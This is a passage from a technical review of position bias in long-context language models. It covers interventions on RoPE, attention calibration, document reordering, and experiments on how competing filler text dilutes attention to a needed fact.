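Their method, Ms-PoE, varies the ratio across heads from 1.2 to 1.8. For each head in each layer, they counted the tokens that received more than three times the average attention from the latest token. Heads with many such tokens, which tended to follow the relevant document when it moved, got ratios near 1.2. Heads that attended mostly to the beginning and end of the input got ratios near 1.8. The table shows Vicuna-7B's percent accuracy on lists of ten documents, with 500 questions per slot.

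| Change to positions | 1st slot | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0 | 57.4 | 64.8 |
| Doubled | 56.0 | 51.0 | 68.0 |
| Divided by 1.5 | 65.2 | 60.0 | 64.0 |
| Divided by 2.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Divided by 1.2 to 1.8, matched to heads (Ms-PoE) | 65.6 | 63.0 | 67.2 |
| Divided by 1.2 to 1.8, random heads | 64.5 | 55.0 | 65.5 |

Stretching the distances lowered accuracy in the first and fifth slots and raised it in the last, as a distance penalty would. Since the text and the model's weights were the same in every row, this is causal evidence that rotation can favour facts near the end of the input. Dividing all positions by 1.5 raised accuracy in the fifth slot by only 2.6 points, or 13 questions in 500. On twenty documents, the slower rotation in *Make Position Uninformative* even deepened the original Vicuna's U-shaped accuracy curve.

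Ms-PoE raised accuracy at the fifth slot by 5.6 points and reduced the gap between the best and worst of the five slots tested from 7.4 points to 4.2. Assigning the same compression ratios to heads at random lowered accuracy at the fifth slot to 55.0. Both versions compressed positions by the same average amount, so weaker decay alone can't explain the improvement. It depended on compressing positions least in the heads that already found the document.

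The gains were much larger on a list of 50 pairs of random identifiers. Vicuna's accuracy was 92% for the first pair, 8% for the thirtieth and 30% for the last. Ms-PoE raised these to 97%, 75% and 58%, and dividing every position by the same ratio gave 96%, 61% and 58%. This is the clearest case of a change in positions improving accuracy in the middle of the input. But distance was not the main obstacle, because the first pair was the easiest to find before the change despite being the farthest from the question. Compressing the positions may have helped by replacing long distances with shorter ones that were more common in training.

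### Pushing documents farther away

Zehle and Aßenmacher (2026), in *Can Calibration of Positional Encodings Enhance Long Context Utilization?*, changed positions in the other direction. They inserted gaps into the position numbering without changing the text, so RoPE encoded some documents as farther apart. One version added a single gap of 10,000 positions between the first and second halves of the list. Another spread gaps along the whole list, with the widest in the middle, and put the first document about 66,000 positions farther from the question.

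They tested lists of 100 documents, about 16,000 tokens, in three runs of 500 questions each. Another language model judged the answers.

| Model | Positions | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Normal | 27.5 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| | One gap of 10,000 | 50.1 | 50.9 | 52.1 |
| | Gaps widest in the middle | 42.2 | 50.6 | 56.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Normal | 56.9 | 53.1 | 56.6 |
| | One gap of 10,000 | 54.4 | 51.9 | 55.1 |
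| | Gaps widest in the middle | 40.5 | 47.5 | 55.5 |

The single gap moved the first document much farther from the question, yet Llama's accuracy on it rose from 27.5% to 50.1%. A steady distance penalty would have lowered it. Accuracy on the last document also rose by nearly eight points, though its distance from the question had not changed. The gap must therefore do something other than offset decay, but it is unclear what.

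Before the change, Llama's accuracy rose from the start of the input to the end, so its gain of more than 17 points in the middle did not correct a U-shaped curve. Qwen's curve was a shallow U, but neither version raised its accuracy in the middle. The widest gaps lowered Qwen's accuracy at the start by 16 points, possibly because of a distance penalty or positions that were rare in its training. Gains on one task also did not carry over to another. When a question needed two facts from 8,000 tokens of text, the single gap raised Qwen's accuracy from 25% to 38% and lowered Llama's from 12% to 11%.

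### Dropping the encoding

The most drastic intervention is to remove RoPE from a trained model. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) do this in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, using a method they call DroPE. They train a model with RoPE, delete the rotations, and briefly train it again on texts of the original length so that it can adjust. In one comparison, a model trained for 14,000 steps with RoPE and 2,000 without it matched the loss of a model that kept RoPE for all 16,000. A model that never had RoPE did worse.

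RoPE helps early in training because it gives attention heads information about token order from the start. Gelberg and colleagues illustrate this with an input of identical tokens. Without a positional encoding, every head has to spread its attention evenly over that input, and it cannot learn from it to prefer the previous token or any other position. On ordinary text, the causal mask eventually supplies information about order, but heads learn to use it slowly.

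The usual way to extend a model to inputs longer than any in its training, used in methods such as YaRN, is to slow the rotations so that the angles stay within the range seen in training. To double the length, YaRN leaves the fast-rotating pairs of dimensions almost unchanged and halves the speed of the slowest. Retrieval heads use these slow pairs to compare content, and the shift in angle is largest for distant tokens. In a needle test at twice the training length, a model with YaRN behaved much as if its input had been cut to the old length. Perplexity stayed low, but the model couldn't find needles far from the question.

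DroPE models retrieved needles at that length without training on longer texts, while YaRN and other ways of rescaling RoPE did far worse. This is good evidence that the encoding causes failures beyond the trained length. The brief retraining changes the whole model, so it is less precise than an intervention on one head, but the retraining texts were all too short to teach the model to read longer inputs.

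DroPE recovers facts far from the question, which in YaRN's case means the early part of the input, not the middle. A higher average needle score also doesn't show that accuracy became more even across positions. *LeRoPE* (2026) reports that models with 2.5 billion parameters retrieved a needle from among similar ones more accurately when they learned their own rotation speeds, but it has a similar limit because its scores average over eleven depths. Dropping RoPE also leaves the causal mask in place, and Wu and colleagues found that small networks with a mask and no positional encoding learned to favour the start of the input. Removing the rotations could therefore replace one position effect with another.

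## Correcting attention by position in trained models

Slowing or removing RoPE's rotations changes attention only indirectly. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) changed the attention weights directly. Their paper, like the one on Ms-PoE, is titled *Found in the Middle*.

### Subtracting what a slot receives anyway

The team ran Vicuna-7B on the twenty-document test and studied the questions the model got wrong when the answer was in the tenth slot. The wrong answers tended to resemble the first document, even after the team shuffled the documents. The documents' average attention weight was U-shaped across the list, and shuffling did not change that. In 74% of these errors, the document that the answer most resembled was among the ten with the most attention.

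To separate position from content, they assumed that the attention to document $x$ in slot $k$ is a sum:

$$\text{Attn}(x,k) = \text{rel}(x) + \text{bias}(k) + \epsilon,$$

where $\text{rel}(x)$ depends on the document's relevance, $\text{bias}(k)$ only on the slot, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The assumption is rough. If one slot drew more attention than another with one document, it also did so with a second document in 83% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. A version in which the two parts multiply fitted about as well.

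They then placed the same dummy document at each position in turn. Its relevance stays the same, so any change in the attention it receives comes from its position. Subtracting the dummy's attention from that of a real document at the same position leaves the part due to content. In this invented example with three documents of equal length, a softmax converts the differences into each document's new share of attention.

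| Slot | Attention to document | Attention to dummy | Difference | Old share | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 7 | 1 | 40% | 9% |
| Middle | 5 | 2 | 3 | 25% | 67% |
| Last | 7 | 5 | 2 | 35% | 24% |

The correction moves the middle document from the least attention to the most. It had a similar effect in Vicuna. When the answer was in the middle of twenty documents, the raw attention weights ranked the right document in the top three 21% of the time, barely above the 15% expected by chance. The corrected weights did so 68% of the time. The raw weights therefore contained information about which document was relevant, but the effect of position obscured it.

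Hsieh and colleagues applied the new shares in the last 16 of the model's 32 layers, keeping the total attention on the documents the same. Changing earlier layers could make the output unstable. The method needs about one extra pass through the model per slot, or about twenty for twenty documents. The table gives percentage accuracy for Vicuna and Tulu, another 7-billion-parameter model, on the Wikipedia questions and on SynthWiki, a set of invented articles about fictional people.

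| Model and questions | Attention | 1st slot | 10th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, Wikipedia | Original | 71.9 | 47.3 | 50.7 |
| | Corrected | 66.4 | 56.2 | 51.8 |
| Tulu, Wikipedia | Original | 56.9 | 35.3 | 46.6 |
| | Corrected | 57.2 | 43.1 | 61.5 |
| Vicuna, SynthWiki | Original | 53.7 | 43.6 | 60.2 |
| | Corrected | 57.8 | 51.2 | 68.8 |
| Tulu, SynthWiki | Original | 80.4 | 60.3 | 95.8 |
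| | Corrected | 82.2 | 75.2 | 96.1 |

Accuracy on answers in the middle of the list rose by 5 to 15 points in all eight combinations of model, question set and list length. The text stayed the same, and the method had no information about which document held the answer. That makes it a better rescue experiment than the one in which Zhu and colleagues directed the attention heads to the right document.

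The gains don't quite match the explanation. If the correction worked only by removing a U-shaped bias, the slots favoured by that bias should gain least. On the Wikipedia questions, Tulu gained 15 points in the last slot and 8 in the middle, so the right-hand side of its U became steeper. This may be due to the softmax step, which also concentrates attention on whichever documents look most relevant. At the setting used, an advantage of 0.0001 in average attention weight multiplies a document's share by about seven. Hsieh and colleagues did not test the subtraction and the softmax step separately.

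Later versions of the method for search models need less computation. Schuhmacher and colleagues needed only two passes to give each 128-token stretch of a document the same total attention, which made later articles easier to find. *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports that stronger correction helped late passages but increasingly hurt early ones, while overall search quality hardly changed. A tradeoff like this is hard to avoid because each head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute.

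### Moving documents to favoured slots

A user can put the important documents where attention is already high instead of correcting the attention. *Attention Basin* (Yi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the attention from the question to each item in a list and found it high at both ends in all ten models tested. The paper calls the dip between the ends the attention basin.

The basin disappeared when punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]" were removed, leaving the list as one block of text. This is hard to reconcile with purely architectural explanations, because the causal mask and the residual connection work the same way with or without punctuation, and an attention curve that they alone produced should have survived. However, stripped text is unlike anything in training, so the model may have stopped treating the documents as separate items.

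Yi and colleagues then used about 400 sample inputs to measure how much attention each slot typically receives in a model's first layer. They put the most relevant of five documents in the slot with the most attention, the second most relevant in the slot with the next most, and so on. The table shows average accuracy across the ten models on two sets of questions that require facts from several documents.

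| Order of documents | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.6 | 32.8 |
| Most relevant first | 42.6 | 32.9 |
| Most relevant last | 43.6 | 34.5 |
| Most relevant at both ends | 42.9 | 32.1 |
| Matched to the model's attention | 44.7 | 34.7 |

Ordering the documents to match the model's attention gained about two points over a random order, but only 1.2 and 0.2 points over simply putting the best document last. Putting the best documents at both ends should help if the bias is U-shaped, but on average it did no better than a random order. Five documents may be too few to have much of a middle.

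Reordering documents is a weaker test of the attention explanation than changing the attention weights. Moving a document changes its distance from the question, its neighbours, the text its tokens can attend to, and which documents can attend to it. Any of these could make a position favourable, and the high attention there might be a by-product. Changing the attention weights leaves all four the same. Reordering also depends on how well the documents are ranked by relevance. In *Lost at the End* (2026), a study of questions about images and text, no reordering beat the default order. The study recommends moving only the item with the answer and comparing results question by question, which directly measures how a correction changes the effect of position.

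### Letting documents attend to one another

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PINE, a method that makes the order of the documents irrelevant. PINE lets every document attend to every other while keeping the usual one-way attention within each.

PINE handles the positional encoding by assigning the documents new positions each time a token attends to them, regardless of their actual order. For a token in document A, PINE puts A last and orders B and C by their attention scores with A, computed without RoPE. If B scores higher, the order becomes C, B, A. For a token in C, C comes last instead.

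The token vectors entering the first layer don't depend on the input order. The mask and the assigned positions don't either, so if a layer's input vectors are independent of the order, its output vectors are too. By induction, the answer is also independent of the order. The proof requires changing both the mask and the assigned positions in every layer and head.

PINE removed the U-shaped curve by construction but did not raise average accuracy much. Using PINE, Llama-3-70B scored 1.2 points above its usual average with ten documents and 2.0 points below it with twenty. The method removed the advantage of the best position along with the disadvantage of the worst. A model that is unaffected by document order can still be equally poor at finding a fact in any position. PINE also took about eight times the normal running time for twenty documents.

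Wang and colleagues report their larger gains on choosing the better of two answers, a task with no middle position. On reasoning problems, their method raised Llama-3-70B's accuracy from 78.9%, with the answers in random order, to 87.6%. That baseline is oddly low, because it is below the unmodified model's scores both when the better answer was always first (87.8%) and when it was always second (80.3%).

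When Wang and colleagues blocked attention between documents but kept RoPE's normal positions, accuracy was generally higher when the answer was in a document near the question. Accuracy differed most from that of the unmodified model when the answer was in an early document, so they attribute the advantage at the start to the mask and the advantage at the end to RoPE. This split is approximate because blocking also deprives documents of useful context. In another comparison, two-way attention without the new positions did almost as well as the full method, scoring 1.5 points lower with twenty documents.

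PINE's weak average may be partly due to how it assigns positions. Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) point out in *RoToR* that these positions change with every token, layer and head, which never happens in training. The scores that determine the order are also so close together that rounding produces ties, and the original order can then affect the result again. Their method keeps one fixed order, such as alphabetical, and rotates it so that each document takes a turn at the end. It did better than PINE, which suggests that unfamiliar positions had reduced PINE's accuracy.

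### A single dimension that carries position

The mask can also influence attention less directly, because early layers may leave a trace of each token's position in its vector and later layers may respond to that trace. Yu, Jiang and colleagues tested this in Mistral-7B with a list of 50 key-value pairs (*Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, 2024). In layers 15 to 20, the model attended to the requested pair, but less when the pair was in the middle of the list.

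The experimenters changed the mask only in layers 2 to 8, so that the requested pair's tokens could no longer attend to anything before the pair, as if it came first. Attention to the pair in layers 15 to 20 then rose, and so did accuracy, wherever the pair was in the input. When the pair was in the middle, attention to it rose nearly to the level found for a pair at the start. The mask and RoPE were unchanged in those later layers, so the early change must have affected them through the tokens' vectors.

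They compared this with changing only the pair's RoPE position. Giving the pair the last pair's position improved accuracy somewhat, but it mostly stayed below the accuracy for pairs at the ends of the list. Giving it the first pair's position lowered accuracy when the pair was actually near the end.

The result has two other possible explanations. Hiding the earlier similar pairs from the correct pair may have reduced interference in its vectors, which would help without any positional signal. It may also have turned the correct pair into something like an attention sink, since Kiya and colleagues created sinks by forcing a token to attend only to itself in early layers. Isolating a wrong pair would help distinguish these explanations, because a sink or a false signal of being first should draw attention to that pair and lower accuracy.

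Yu and colleagues next looked for traces of position in a model's vectors by averaging them over 2,000 random strings. The values of some dimensions rose or fell steadily with position, even in models without positional encoding. When the researchers subtracted a constant from one of these dimensions (number 213 in Mistral) for a single pair, attention to that pair increased.

Their correction multiplies one such dimension by 0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1. It applies only in the middle layers, and only to the attention computed for the last token. They chose the dimension and the factor by testing candidates on 100 key-value examples. The table shows percentage accuracy on lists of 140 pairs, by the depth of the requested pair in the list.

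| Model | Dimension | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B | Original | 98.6 | 67.0 | 62.4 | 83.4 | 100.0 |
| | Scaled | 97.6 | 95.8 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 99.6 |
| MPT-30B | Original | 71.4 | 34.8 | 31.6 | 41.6 | 74.0 |
| | Scaled | 99.0 | 65.8 | 48.6 | 46.6 | 69.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | Original | 74.2 | 39.0 | 70.4 | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| | Scaled | 41.2 | 17.0 | 49.6 | 76.8 | 84.8 |

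Gemma shows the cleanest correction of a U-shaped curve in these experiments. The gap between its best and worst depths shrank from 38 points to 4, with almost no loss at the ends. Llama-2-13B got worse, mostly near the start, as we would expect from weakening a signal that favours early text. MPT doesn't fit that explanation, because it gained 28 points at the very start.

On the questions with twenty Wikipedia documents, the method raised accuracy by 1.4 to 10 points in all seven RoPE models when the answer was in the tenth document. In Vicuna-7B, factors above 1 moved attention towards the start, negative factors moved it towards the end, and accuracy was highest where attention was most even. This graded response to the factor is good causal evidence that the dimension influences where the model attends. Yu and colleagues add that newer models such as Qwen2.5 are already almost perfect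 on these retrieval tasks, which leaves little to correct.

### Answer options that cannot see the text

The mask can make a model miss a fact even in a short input. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came first. When the passage came after the question and options, accuracy was 54.5%, about the same as with no passage.

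Suppose the passage mentions that an owl escaped and one option is "owl". If the option comes first, its vector can't reflect anything in the passage, and the model has to match the two at the last token. Ok and Lee tested two other explanations for the lower accuracy with the options first. Models could repeat the options at least as well in that order, so losing information about the options doesn't explain the gap. An unfamiliar format explains little of it, because instruction tuning made no difference to the gap and five worked examples with the options first raised accuracy by only 3.1 points.

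They then intervened on the path from the options to the passage:

| Order and change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.3 |
| Passage first, options blocked from attending to it | 42.5 |
| Passage last | 54.5 |
| Passage last, option vectors copied from the good order | 60.5 |
| Passage last, options repeated after it | 62.8 |

Blocking the path lowered scores by 26.8 points, which overstates how much the path normally matters. The blocked models scored 12 points lower than models given the passage last, even though the options can't attend to the passage in that order either. Some of the loss must therefore come from disturbing a trained model, or from the passage being unable to attend to the options, as it can when it comes last. Copying the option vectors restored about 40% of the difference between the two orders, but this is also an imperfect measure of the path because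 the vectors may already contain the model's choice of answer. Repeating the options restored 56% and requires no change to the model.

Models that read in both directions support the same conclusion, with a gap of 2.3 points in encoder-decoder models and almost zero in encoders. This failure differs from the loss in the middle because the neglected passage came last, usually the best place for a fact, and the passages in these datasets averaged only about 70 to 305 tokens. The study shows that information can come too late to help the model process earlier tokens, however much attention it receives afterward. Nelson Liu's team saw the same effect when putting a copy of the request early in the prompt made GPT-3.5-Turbo perfect at finding key-value pairs.

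### Where correcting the bias is not enough

Attention sorting, an older method, runs the model, moves the documents that received the most attention to the end of the list, and repeats this several times. In *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked why one round isn't enough. If position distorts the attention scores, subtracting or dividing out the distortion should make further rounds unnecessary. They estimated the distortion from the low-scoring documents in each input, most of which are irrelevant, and tested the correction on 600 SynthWiki questions with about 28,000 tokens of text.

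| Method | Llama-2-7B-32K | YaRN-Llama-2-7B-64K |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8 | 35.8 |
| One round | 94.8 | 47.2 |
| One round, corrected for position | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| Five rounds | 95.5 | 70.7 |

The correction made no difference in the first model, where a single round already moved the right document almost to the end. In the second model, which strongly favours recent text, it closed 37% of the gap between one round and five. Tang and colleagues chose the settings using the same questions on which they report results, so the 37% may be too high. An automated research system designed and ran the study and wrote most of the paper, with human review.

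One explanation is that position does more than add a removable offset to the attention scores. If a distant document's relevance barely affects those scores, subtraction can't recover it, but moving the document closer and running the model again can. Hsieh and colleagues' results on SynthWiki fit this explanation. When the answer was in the tenth slot, their correction raised Tulu's accuracy from 60% to 75%, while attention sorting raised it to 94%. On the Wikipedia questions, though, the correction gave Tulu a higher average than sorting did.

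Position bias can also enter after attention, when the model produces its output. *Logit-Attention Divergence* (2026) studied a model that had to pick the right image out of four, and found that its attention often identified the right image when its output was wrong. Choosing the image with the most attention gave 42% accuracy, and correcting the attention for position raised this to 64%. Also correcting for the output's preference for certain positions raised it to 71%.

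In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) report a more general failure. Raising the attention that small models give to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24% did not improve prediction overall. They conclude that average attention largely describes what a model does without controlling it. But these tokens rarely contain the needed fact, and the distances were under 100 tokens, so the experiment barely tests whether raising attention to evidence would help. In one of the models that Liu tested, accuracy held up until the evidence had lost about half its usual attention and then collapsed, so small increases may have no effect except near that threshold.

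### From a working correction to a cause

A correction can restore accuracy without revealing what had lowered the attention, as with the rescues of retrieval heads. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave the root cause of the attention bias open. A correction is more specific evidence if it raises accuracy only at positions where accuracy was low, as in Gemma, than if it raises accuracy everywhere.

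Experiments that change the causal mask, or the positional information it leaves in the tokens' vectors, give better evidence of where the bias comes from. They suggest that the advantage at the start of the input comes mainly from the mask, as Chowdhury's theory of untrained networks would suggest. RoPE seems to contribute more to the advantage at the end. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* also describes the mask and the positional encoding as favoring opposite ends of the input. But the mask only makes positional information available, and how strongly later heads respond to it depends on training. This could explain why Qwen2.5 shows almost no loss on these tasks despite having the same kind of mask.

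These corrections also leave the number of competing tokens unchanged. Hsieh and colleagues redistribute a fixed total of attention among the documents, so their method can't restore attention that the documents as a group have lost to other text. Methods that sharpen the softmax as the input grows address that problem.

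## Neutral filler against competing filler at equal length

If dilution makes models miss facts, the kind of text around a fact should matter more than the amount, because tokens with higher logits get a larger share of attention. Researchers can test this by keeping input length fixed and changing only the filler.

### How much attention extra tokens take

Suppose the needed token has the logit $s$, and each of $N$ other tokens has a logit that is lower by a margin $D$. The needed token's attention weight is then

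$$a = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + N e^{s-D}} = \frac{1}{1 + N e^{-D}}.$$

With $D = 10$, each neutral token adds about 1/22,000 as much to the denominator as the needed token does. A competing token with the same logit adds as much as the needed token does, or about as much as 22,000 neutral tokens, so a single competing token keeps the needed token's weight below one half at any length.

| Other tokens, with $D = 10$ | No rival | One equal rival | Ten equal rivals |
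|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 32,000 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Solving for the margin gives

$$D = \ln N + \ln \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

For the needed token to keep 90% of the attention weight, its pre-softmax score must exceed the others' by 9.1 among 1,000 tokens, 12.6 among 32,000 and 16.0 among a million. The required margin grows by only 0.69 each time the length doubles, but a head with a fixed margin eventually gives the needed token less than 90% of the weight.

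Real logits are not all equal, but Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Let's (not) just put things in Context* that softmax still limits the needed token's attention weight. If at least $m$ other tokens have logits within $D$ of the needed token's, its weight is at most $1/(1 + m e^{-D})$, however low the remaining logits are. Whether this matters in practice depends on the margins that trained heads achieve and on how much lost attention a model can tolerate.

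### Contradictions and look-alikes

Yinuo Liu, whose 126,473 trials were cited earlier as correlational evidence, compared different fillers at the same length. Each input contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" at a random depth and ended by asking for the river's code. The neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The competing filler was more statements of the same form, each with its own code and a noun drawn at random from a list of 51. In a third condition, Liu kept the model from attending to the neutral filler but left the other tokens at their original positions.

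The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens. The middle column gives the median probability of the right code, relative to its probability when the input contained no filler.

| Filler | Relative probability of the right code | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, visible | 0.996 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Neutral, hidden from attention | 0.30 | 0.48–0.54 |
| Competing | 0.009 | 0.11–0.21 (range from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens) |

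Visible neutral text barely reduced this model's accuracy. This is also evidence against a strong distance penalty, since the statement was on average about 16,000 tokens from the question. Three of the other four models showed the same pattern at up to 4,000 tokens, while OLMo-2-1B's accuracy fell to 0.91 at 2,048 tokens.

Because the nouns in the competing filler were random, some statements gave a different code for the river. A 32,000-token input contained about 50 of these contradictions on average, and nothing marked the original statement as correct. Even a perfect reader would have had to guess, with about a 2% chance of being right.

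In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, Liu could separate the effect of contradictions from that of statements that only looked similar. Accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 without a contradiction and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. The number of added statements about other nouns explained at most 0.3% of the variance in the loss. Every competing input of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction, so Liu could not measure the effect of similar statements alone at those lengths. The experiment is strong evidence that contradictions reduce accuracy, but much weaker evidence that models miss an unambiguous fact because similar text surrounds it.

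The contradictions raised the loss more than an even split of probability among the competing codes would have. At 2,048 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's average loss was 1.37 with one contradiction and 2.24 with two, while an even split would have given 0.69 and 1.10. One possible reason is that the model often assigned most of its probability to a wrong code.

Liu also measured attention in the eight heads that attended most to the statement when there was no filler. With competing filler, the statement's share of these heads' attention fell from 0.51–0.77 to 0.17–0.31. In the correlations described earlier, this attention predicted the loss far better than input length did.

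This comparison favours attention because length ranged only from 512 to 2,048 tokens and so was unlikely to explain much. However, the gap between attention and length remained large in two models tested on longer inputs. In inputs without contradictions, attention explained only 2 to 10% of the variance, so most of its predictive power came from inputs with more than one possible answer. Because Liu did not intervene on attention, low attention may be a sign of the model's indecision rather than its cause.

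### The strongest rival

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, focus on the single strongest distractor. The more distractors there are, the likelier it is that one of them gets an unusually high logit. If the $N$ distractors have independent logits from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability that all of them stay below a threshold $b$ is

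$$\Phi(b/\sigma)^N,$$

where $\Phi(b/\sigma)$ is the probability for one distractor. This falls towards zero as $N$ grows. To stay ahead, the needed token's logit has to rise at least as fast as $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, which is 3.7 standard deviations for 1,000 distractors and 4.6 for 32,000.

This growth is slower than the $\ln N$ in the dilution formula because it only keeps the strongest distractor from outscoring the fact. Thousands of weaker distractors can still take most of the attention between them. In two open models, the logits did not follow a bell curve, and in inputs of 100 sentences they were not independent. The strongest distractor's logit was still close to the predicted value in most tests.

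The behavioural evidence comes from small samples. GPT-4o found a fact among 100 sentences in all ten trials, and in eight of ten at each of three greater lengths, up to 1,000 sentences. These inputs also contained decoys with different values. Another test used 50 distractor sentences throughout and varied how many were decoys, which repeated the needed sentence with a different number. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 100% with no decoys to 67% with one, 33% with two and 7% with five, with 15 trials per condition.

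These decoys are contradictions too, so a random choice among the candidate numbers would have been right 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. When the decoys instead gave a number with a different label, such as a backup code, accuracy stayed at 100%. This agrees with Liu's finding that look-alikes do little harm in short inputs.

In a larger test with 300 records, about 20,000 tokens, look-alikes that did not contradict the answer did lower accuracy somewhat. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 100% among unrelated records and 89% when every record had the same form but concerned a different character. The 89% reflects only four errors in 36 answers, and 35% of all calls to the model failed.

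### Hiding the filler from attention

If dilution were the only problem, filler that no token can attend to would not reduce accuracy. Du and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study of input length by putting filler between the evidence and the question and blocking all attention to it. The softmax denominator therefore included the same tokens as in the short input, and only the distance between the evidence and the question changed. The table gives accuracy without filler and the percentage points lost when the blocked filler was added.

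| Task | Llama-8B, no filler | Loss, 7,500 tokens | Loss, 30,000 tokens | Mistral-7B, no filler | Loss, 7,500 tokens | Loss, 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0 | 35.0 | 50.0 | 66.0 | 11.0 | 34.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 3.3 | 19.6 | 64.5 | 4.8 | 15.1 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 62.8 | 15.9 | 21.1 | 53.8 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 22.0 | 50.0 | 34.8 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

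Dilution by the filler cannot explain these losses. Du and colleagues conclude that length alone hurts performance, even with perfect retrieval, and link the effect to a positional bias that models learn in training.

The support for perfect retrieval is less direct. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, the Llama model recited the evidence exactly for 970 of 1,000 exam questions, but its accuracy on those questions fell by 24%. Recitation was tested separately from answering, and a model that can repeat a passage on request may still fail to attend to it while solving a problem.

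Liu replies that hidden filler is not a fair test of length, because a stretch of thousands of positions with no visible tokens never occurs in training, and the gap itself may cause errors. On the river task, hiding 32,000 tokens of random numbers lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same numbers visible did not lower it. The statement and question had the same positions in both cases, so RoPE rotated them by the same amount, and distance alone cannot explain the difference.

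A result from Du and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Llama lost 50 points on programming when the filler was hidden but only 19 when it was visible blank space, so hiding the filler must itself have done some harm.

The reply shows that masking can be harmful, but not why. Gaps in the position numbering do not always reduce accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose when Zehle and Aßenmacher inserted a gap of 10,000 positions into a list of documents. The damage also varied between models in Liu's tests and was much smaller in Qwen2.5-0.5B. One way to test whether the gaps cause the harm would be to train a model briefly on inputs that contain them and see whether the harm disappears.

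Blank space is a poor neutral filler too. On exam questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler. At 4,096 tokens, it scored 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with the text hidden and 36.0% with blank space. In the earlier experiment, Du and colleagues put blank space before the evidence and kept the evidence next to the question. Some of the accuracy loss in that experiment may therefore come from how unusual thousands of blank tokens are as input, rather than from the input's length.

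### The first tenth of the hard passages

More realistic competitors are passages about the right subject that don't contain the answer. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, varied the share of these hard passages while holding the input length fixed at up to 128,000 tokens. They used a search program to find the hard passages in Wikipedia and GPT-4o-mini to check that none gave the answer. The rest of the filler was either one repeated text about grass and sky or random Wikipedia passages. The passages were in random order, and each condition had 200 questions.

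The table shows percentage accuracy at 128,000 tokens on questions people had typed into Google. The repeated text made up the rest of the filler.

| Model | No hard passages | 10% hard | 100% hard | Part of the total loss in the first 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 45.5 | 32.5 | 63% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 50% |

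The first tenth of the hard passages caused half or more of the loss here and in many other settings, though only 22% for Qwen3-Next-80B on PopQA, another set of questions. If every hard passage did equal damage, the first tenth would cause 10%. Unlike the contradictions in the river task, these passages left the right answer clear, so they are better evidence that competing text makes models miss facts.

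A tenth of an input with about 1,000 passages is about 100 passages. When only 1% of the passages were hard, or about ten, Llama-3.1-8B lost 1.5 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost none. In 4,000-token inputs, where about three hard passages made up a tenth of the text, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy did not fall. The number of hard passages may therefore matter more than their share of the text.

Gao and colleagues attribute the curve to dilution. They measured logits in Llama-3.1-8B's retrieval heads, which they found using the query-focused score with logits in place of attention weights. The right passage's logits were about 7 to 10 higher than those of the repeated text, but only 2 to 3 higher than those of the hard passages. On average, the two margins differed by 5.83, so a token in a hard passage added about 340 times as much to the softmax denominator as a token of repeated text.

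To see why the first competitors take the most attention, treat each passage as one unit and suppose the input holds 1,000 of them. If a share $p$ is hard, with a margin of 2.5, and the rest has a margin of 8.5, the right passage's weight is

$$a(p) = \frac{1}{1 + 1000\,(1-p)\,e^{-8.5} + 1000\,p\,e^{-2.5}}.$$

Attention to the right passage falls from 0.83 with no hard passages to 0.11 with 10% and 0.01 with 100%. Nearly all of the drop occurs with the first 10% of hard passages.

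The measured margins support this account, but the experiment did not change them. The margins are also averages over whole passages. Because softmax exponentiates logits, a few tokens with very high logits can take far more attention than the average implies. Accuracy fell much less than attention does in the example, so the model must either tolerate a large loss of attention or find the answer another way.

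### Attempts to widen the margin

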